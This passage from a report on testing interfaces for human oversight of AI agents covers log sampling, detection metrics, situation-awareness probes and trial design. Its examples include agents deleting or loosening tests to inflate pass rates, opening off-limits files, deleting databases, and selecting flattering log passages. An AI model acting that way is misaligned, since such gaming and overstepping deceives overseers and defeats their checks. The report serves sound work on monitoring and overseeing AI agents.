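| Random reading of raw passages | Nothing directly | That overseers will recognise a problem when they reach it |

Older work also supports keeping the inputs visible, including work on naval officers who wanted the raw data before deciding whether to fire. Opening the trace every time a number changes would take too long, but the trace is worth opening before accepting finished work, deleting data or publishing a result.

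### Reading passages at random

Drill-down starts from an indicator on the screen, so it can't help with a problem that no indicator covers. If the pass rate, the total and the token count all look normal, the overseer has no reason to click on anything. The interface should therefore also show the overseer some randomly chosen raw passages to read.

People who evaluate AI agents already make the case for reading logs. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) argues that evaluators can't anticipate everything an agent will do, and that reading a few logs closely is more informative than additional runs. The paper doesn't measure this, but there are good examples. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), which compares agents on standard benchmarks, reports that one agent's instructions contained questions from the benchmark it was taking. The problem didn't show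 in the accuracy scores and was found in the logs only after the evaluations were finished.

*Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) describes an audit of 6,390 transcripts by the UK's AI Security Institute, in which one model had submitted a refusal instead of an attempt on about 30% of its tasks. A pass rate would count each refusal as a failure, so the model would look less capable than it was.

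In both cases, software did much of the reading. Limited evidence suggests that such software does better with full records. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* describes another audit in which one model found 83.3% of a benchmark's flaws without the full transcripts and 91.7% with them. That gain could be as little as one more flaw out of 12. Results were inconsistent on a second benchmark, which had only summaries of the transcripts.

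Random reading is good at finding habits and poor at finding single events. Suppose a run has 1,000 steps and the overseer reads ten separate passages of 11 steps each. That covers 11% of the run, so the chance of seeing any one particular step, such as the deletion of a database, is only 11%. But if the agent does something wrong in 2% of its steps, scattered through the run, the chance of seeing at least one of them is:

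1 − 0.98¹¹⁰ ≈ 89%

For single dangerous actions, an overseer needs an alarm or a request for approval.

The same arithmetic applies across runs. If 2% of runs contain a severe problem, as in Transluce's sessions, an overseer would have to read about 35 random runs in full for an even chance of finding one, and about 150 for a 95% chance. Few people will read that many, so a team could share the reading. A small sample with no problems is also weak reassurance, because after 30 clean random passages, as many as 10% of all passages could still contain a problem.

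Software should pick the passages at random, because an agent might choose flattering ones and a busy overseer might choose short ones. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* also recommends choosing some runs deliberately, such as those that nearly hit a limit, or those that succeeded in suspiciously few steps, which may mean that the agent found a shortcut. The interface should keep these separate from the random passages, because suspicious runs are useful for finding problems but not for estimating how often they occur.

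An overseer can turn a finding in the raw trace into a new indicator. Transluce's researchers chose the two kinds of misbehaviour to measure by reviewing individual sessions. They wrote a detailed definition of each for the model that would judge the rest, tried the definitions on 100 randomly chosen sessions, and rewrote them after checking the cases the model had marked as severe. An overseer who finds a deleted test can simply add "tests removed" to the display for every later run.

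## Testing whether a display helps

Indicators on a screen compete for the overseer's attention, so adding a sensible one can still make the whole interface worse. To test whether a finished interface helps, a team can give people recorded runs with known faults and see which faults they catch. The same display may look good on one measure and bad on another.

### What each measure can hide

| Measure | What it records | What it can hide |
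|---|---|---|
| Faults detected | The share of faulty runs that people flag | Someone who flags every run scores 100% |
| False alarms | The share of clean runs that people flag | Someone who flags nothing gets a perfect score |
| Time to detection | The time between a fault appearing and someone flagging it | Missed faults have no time, so the average may cover only the easy ones |
| Correct diagnosis | The share of flagged faults that people explain correctly | The faults they never flagged, and lucky guesses from a short list |
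| Workload | Ratings of effort, or performance on a second task | The work may feel easy because people missed the problem |
| Confidence when wrong | Average confidence in wrong judgements | How many wrong judgements there were |

Detections and false alarms only make sense together. A standard way to combine them is a score called d′ ("d-prime"):

d′ = z(share of faulty runs flagged) − z(share of clean runs flagged)

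Here z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 80% becomes 0.84 and 10% becomes −1.28. Suppose people flag 60% of faulty runs and 10% of clean ones with an old display, and 80% and 24% with a new one. d′ is about 1.5 for both displays. The new display makes people flag more runs, but they are no better at telling faulty runs from clean ones. That might still be worthwhile if missing a fault does far more harm than a needless check, but telling people to be more suspicious might have had the same effect.

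It is safer to report detection times as the share of all faults that people caught within one minute, two minutes and so on, because this also counts the faults they missed. Average confidence when wrong can mislead for a similar reason. If a display prevents the obvious mistakes, the few that remain will be the convincing ones, so average confidence in them may rise even though the display is helping. It is more worrying when confidence rises and accuracy doesn't, as happened with the Magentic-UI design that put ticks beside the agent's claims.

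### What time pressure changed

Which display works best may depend on whether the person using it is in a hurry. Coury and Boulette (1992), in *Time Stress and the Processing of Visual Displays*, trained 20 people to use four readings to identify which of four states a simulated system was in. Half saw the readings as separate numbers, and the others saw a polygon whose shape depended on the same four values. Everyone practised until they were at least 90% accurate.

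The next day, participants had to answer within a time limit based on their own average speed at the end of training.

| Time allowed | Correct with numbers | Correct with polygon |
|---|---|---|
| No limit (training) | 98% | 93% |
| 100% of own average | 90% | 81% |
| 50% | 88% | 80% |
| 25% | 58% | 73% |

Halving the time made almost no difference to either group. When it was halved again, the group with numbers did 30 percentage points worse, and the polygon became the better display. Anyone who stopped testing at the 50% limit would have chosen the wrong display for an emergency.

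Each person's time limits depended on their own speed in training, which complicates the comparison. The polygon group was about twice as fast, so it had about half as much time. But the reversal also appears when the groups had similar amounts of time. With about 1.8 seconds to view the readings, people were right 88% of the time with numbers and 81% with the polygon. With about 0.9 seconds, they were right 58% of the time with numbers and 80% with the polygon.

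Coury and Boulette also separated wrong answers from failures to answer in time. At the tightest time limit, failures to answer made up more than half of the errors with each display. Wrong answers with the polygon were most common when the readings were near the boundary between two states. Participants judged these ambiguous cases better with the numbers unless time was very short. Coury and Boulette therefore recommend showing both formats, although this experiment didn't test them together.

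The polygon redraws raw values and adds no change or rate, so the result isn't evidence for derived quantities. That result does show that a test needs a limit tight enough to hurt performance, and some ambiguous cases as well as obvious ones.

### Overview displays for plant operators

Two studies of industrial overview displays put operators under more realistic pressure by giving them something else to do at the same time. *Functional Versus Schematic Overview Displays* (Tharanathan, Bullemer and colleagues, 2010) tested 18 professional operators from two refining sites. The schematic display put numbers on a diagram of the equipment, so operators had to remember each reading's limits. The functional display grouped the same variables by their role in the process and used shapes to show the limits and how close each reading was to them.

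Operators matched pictures of flags on one screen while watching a recording of a plant upset on another. They said aloud when they noticed a reading change state, for example from normal to abnormal. The recording paused twice in each scenario for questions, such as whether a particular flow had been normal, abnormal or in alarm.

With the functional display, operators detected 28.8% of the changes, compared with 11.9% with the schematic. They answered 62.8% of the questions correctly, compared with 56.4%. They matched about as many flags with either display, so they don't seem to have gained awareness by neglecting the flag-matching task. But they still missed over 70% of the changes with the functional display, and detection improved less in the more complex scenarios, where they presumably needed the most help.

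The shapes and the arrangement changed together, so the study can't separate their effects. Operators favoured the shapes in their comments, but nobody tested the shapes alone. Bowden (2014), in *Influences of Display Design and Task Management Strategy on Situation Awareness*, raises further objections to the team's 2012 article on the two displays. Only the functional display had the new coloured indicators, and operators watched a recording, so they couldn't act on what they saw as they would at work. The 2012 article also didn't test whether operators could predict what would happen next.

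*Evaluating Skill-, Rule-, and Knowledge-based Design* (Vargas, 2015), a University of Idaho thesis, compared three newer designs with 48 operators at a plant in South Africa, 16 for each display. "Calm Water" was a flat line with peaks and valleys where readings had left their normal range. "Heat Map" used shades of colour for present and past readings, and "Visual Thesaurus" used shapes resembling gauges. Every operator also had an ordinary schematic display and a separate system to keep running. They clicked a button whenever a reading changed state.

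| Display | Changes detected | Average response time | Reported workload (0 to 100) | Awareness questions correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm Water | 35% | 27 seconds | 65 | 33% |
| Heat Map | 28% | 29 seconds | 55 | 40% |
| Visual Thesaurus | 27% | 38 seconds | 65 | 42% |

Calm Water had the best detection but the lowest awareness score, while Heat Map had the lowest reported workload, so which display ranks best could depend on the measure. Calm Water's lead in detection and Visual Thesaurus's slowness were statistically significant, but the differences in workload and awareness could be due to chance.

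Calm Water also had an advantage in its buttons, which turned bold when a reading changed state. An operator could have watched only the buttons and ignored the peaks and valleys. Vargas thinks this unlikely because Calm Water's awareness scores weren't significantly worse than those of the other displays. But this is weak evidence with only 16 people per display, especially since Calm Water's average was the lowest. In a test of an agent interface, the button for reporting a fault should look the same whether or not there is one.

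Vargas didn't analyse clicks on readings that hadn't changed, so nobody can calculate d′ for the three displays. The scenarios also contained 24 to 47 changes in about nine minutes, or 160 to 313 an hour. A plant has about three abnormal situations an hour in an ordinary week and 53 an hour during an upset. Vargas suspects that the scenarios' fast pace lowered the detection rates.

The study also provides little evidence on whether showing past readings helps operators. Heat Map included them, but operators did not need them in any scenario, and no question required a prediction. A trial of a trend display has to include problems that a trend would help someone solve.

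### Freezing a run to ask questions

The pauses in these studies come from the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, or SAGAT, which Endsley developed in the 1980s. It measures what people know about a situation by interrupting them and asking. A tester could use it with agent overseers as follows:

1. List what the overseer needs to know and write questions covering all three levels of situation awareness.
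2. Let the overseer practise answering during three to five trial freezes.
3. Start the run and have the overseer supervise it as usual.
4. After at least three to five minutes, freeze the run at a random moment and blank every screen.
5. Ask a random selection of the questions for up to two minutes, encouraging the overseer to guess when unsure.
6. Restore the screens and continue. Further freezes should be at least a minute apart.
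7. Compare the answers with the true values, using margins of error chosen beforehand, and report each question or level separately.

When the same people try every display, 30 to 60 answers per question per display have usually been enough. The table gives sample questions for a freeze at minute 50 of the invented coding run, in which the agent had also loosened a test at minute 18.

| Level | Question | Correct answer |
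|---|---|---|
| Perception | How many tests are passing? | 66, accepting 64 to 68 |
| Perception | Has the agent edited any existing tests? | Yes |
| Comprehension | Is progress faster or slower than half an hour ago? | Slower |
| Comprehension | Which newly passing test may not reflect a better program? | The one the agent loosened |
| Projection | At the present rate of spending, will the budget last until minute 80? | No, it will run out at about minute 72 |
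| Projection | Will all the tests pass before the budget runs out? | Whatever happens in the rest of the recording |

Overseers must not be able to predict when they will be questioned or what they will be asked. If every question is about tokens, they will watch the token count, and they may score better while noticing less about everything else.

Freezing a run may change how people oversee it. Endsley tested this with six former fighter pilots who flew 90 simulated missions. Neither freezing the simulation nor expecting a freeze significantly changed how many aircraft the pilots shot down or how often they were shot down. But six people are too few to rule out a small effect, and a pause could help an overseer by giving them time to think.

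Blanking the screen also makes the answers depend on memory. An overseer who can find the token count in two seconds has little reason to memorise it. *Situation awareness based on eye movements in relation to the task environment*, by de Winter, Eisma and colleagues, compared freeze questions with eye tracking. Participants watched a set of dials and reported when a pointer crossed a threshold. Every 90 seconds the screen went blank, and they wrote down the state of the dials. Their scores on this were low and only weakly related to how many crossings they detected. How often they had looked at a dial during a crossing predicted detection much better, with a correlation of 0.78 across individuals. That correlation is partly to be expected, since it is hard to notice a crossing without looking at the dial. Eye tracking also can't show whether an overseer who looked at an edited test understood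 what the edit did.

*Measuring Situation Awareness* (2026), which draws together 14 earlier reviews, still recommends SAGAT as the best current practice. Much of the evidence for SAGAT comes from Endsley's own reviews. Salmon, in *Measuring Situation Awareness in Complex Systems*, also supports freeze questions and doubts the validity of asking people afterwards how aware they were.

A test still needs to count the faults people catch, even if it measures awareness well. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), an analysis of 87 studies, found only a moderate association between awareness and task performance. Derived displays may also print the answer to a question meant to measure awareness. An overseer who has just read "16 to 22 minutes left" can answer the question about minute 80 without understanding why the agent is spending so much. The test should therefore include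 some questions whose answers aren't on any of the screens.

### A trial for agent oversight

To isolate the effect of derived values, which no study of agent oversight has yet done, a trial could show three groups the same recorded runs of a coding agent:

- The raw-only group gets the trace, the files and a log of readings taken every ten minutes, with no calculations.
- The derived-only group gets changes, rates, trends and forecasts computed from those records, but can't open the records themselves.
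- The group with both gets the derived values with their inputs beside them and links to the trace.

The raw-only group needs the earlier readings as well as the latest ones. Otherwise the trial would test whether seeing the history helps, not whether calculating changes from it helps. The derived-only group inevitably sees less information, so the fairest test of adding derived values to an interface is to compare the raw-only group with the group that sees both. Material shown to more than one group should have the same position and type size on every screen where it appears.

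People should judge some runs under a relaxed time limit and others under a tight one. If people in a pilot test take four minutes on average with the raw display, the limits could be eight minutes and one minute. Both limits should be the same for all three groups, because the time available to stop an agent from deleting a database doesn't depend on which display the person is using.

The testers then plant four kinds of fault. The predictions in the table follow from the reasoning and experiments in earlier sections.

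| Fault | Example | Best group, relaxed limit | Best group, tight limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad state | The agent has opened a password file that is off limits | Raw-only and both | Raw-only, narrowly |
| Slow drift | Tokens per newly passing test rise by a fifth every ten minutes | Derived-only and both, narrowly | Derived-only and both, clearly |
| Reversal | The number of passing tests climbs to 60, then slips to 52 | Little difference | Derived-only and both |
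| Misleading derived value | The agent deletes four failing tests and the pass rate rises to 100% | Raw-only and both | Raw-only |

The prediction for the reversal depends on the window, because a derived display showing only "+12 since the start" would hide the recent fall. The prediction in the last row is the least certain. People with both raw and derived information could notice that the total has dropped from 70 tests to 66, but with a minute to decide they may read only the 100% figure.

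Half of the runs should be clean, so the testers can measure false alarms. Some clean runs should look alarming, such as one where the agent deletes tests because the user asked it to remove a feature. For each run, participants decide whether to let the agent continue, name any fault they see and rate their confidence. The testers can ask about workload at the end of each set of runs. They should use SAGAT freezes only in separate live runs, so the freezes don't interfere with the time limits.

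The team should write down beforehand which results would count against derived displays. The most damaging result would be that people with derived values caught no more drifts and reversals under the tight limit than people with raw records, since derived values should help most with those faults. It would also count against derived displays if the group with both caught fewer bad states or deleted tests than the raw-only group, because the derived values would then be drawing attention away from the evidence. If detection rose but d′ did not, the display would only have made people more suspicious.

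Even a clear result might not carry over to real work, where far fewer than half of an agent's runs may be faulty, and people may become less watchful when faults are rare.

### How many people the trial needs

Suppose people catch 60% of the drifting runs with one display and 80% with another. The number of independent judgements needed for each display is approximately:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

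Here p₁ and p₂ are the two detection rates. The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level, and the 0.84 to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of finding the difference if it is real. With rates of 0.6 and 0.8, the calculation is:

n = 7.84 × (0.24 + 0.16) / 0.04 ≈ 79

Slightly different versions of the formula give up to 82 judgements, so about 80 is a reasonable target. Smaller differences need many more, such as about 290 for each display to tell 70% from 80%.

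In the full trial, each person could judge 16 runs. Eight would be clean, and the other eight would cover each kind of fault once under each time limit. Each person would then give only one judgement for each comparison, so the trial would need 80 people in each group, or 240 in all. Most of the studies of agent interfaces described earlier had fewer than 40 participants.

If ten people each judge eight drifting runs, the 80 judgements aren't independent. Someone who always checks the spending rate may catch all eight drifts, while someone who never does may miss them all. After each person's first few answers, the rest reveal more about that person's habits than about the display.

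If each person makes m judgements and the correlation between them is ρ, the effective number of independent judgements is roughly:

total judgements / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

With eight judgements per person and a correlation of 0.2, the divisor is 2.4. The 80 judgements then give only as much information as about 33 independent ones, and the chance of detecting the difference between 60% and 80% falls to about 45%. To compensate, the trial would need 192 judgements for each display, which means 24 people instead of ten.

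A small team that can't test everything properly could therefore test one question. It could compare a raw-only display with one that shows both raw state and derived quantities, for slow drifts under the tight limit. Each group would have 24 people, and each person would judge eight drifting runs and eight clean ones. The correlation of 0.2 is a guess, which the team should check in a pilot test.

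Testing every display on everyone can reduce the number of people needed, because each person can be compared with themselves, but the analysis has to take this into account. Bowden had 24 people each use four displays to monitor eight simulated processes. They predicted problems more accurately with graphics (89%) than with numbers (80%). But the analysis treated the 96 trials as if they came from 96 different people, which could have hidden real differences and makes the difference between graphics and numbers harder to trust. That difference was also the only significant one among eight similar comparisons, so it could be due to chance.

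People also improve with practice. In the Idaho study, operators answered 34% of the awareness questions correctly in their first scored scenario and 43% in their second. If everyone used the raw display first, the later displays would look better than they are, so the order has to vary between participants.

If all 80 people judge the same drifting run, the result may apply only to that run, so the testers should make several versions of each fault and show every version with every display.

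### Preference and speed

Asking people which display they like is much easier than running this trial, but it can give the wrong answer. Operators in the Idaho study said Visual Thesaurus appeared easier to use than the other displays, although they responded most slowly with it. Trujillo's pilots preferred a dial that didn't improve their estimates. Naive realism, the misplaced faith in lifelike displays, may be one reason. Preference can still help predict whether anyone will keep a display open, so testers should ask about it but report it separately.

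Speed alone can be just as misleading. In a trial where half the runs are clean, someone who approves every run after two seconds will be faster than anyone else and right half the time, but will miss every fault.
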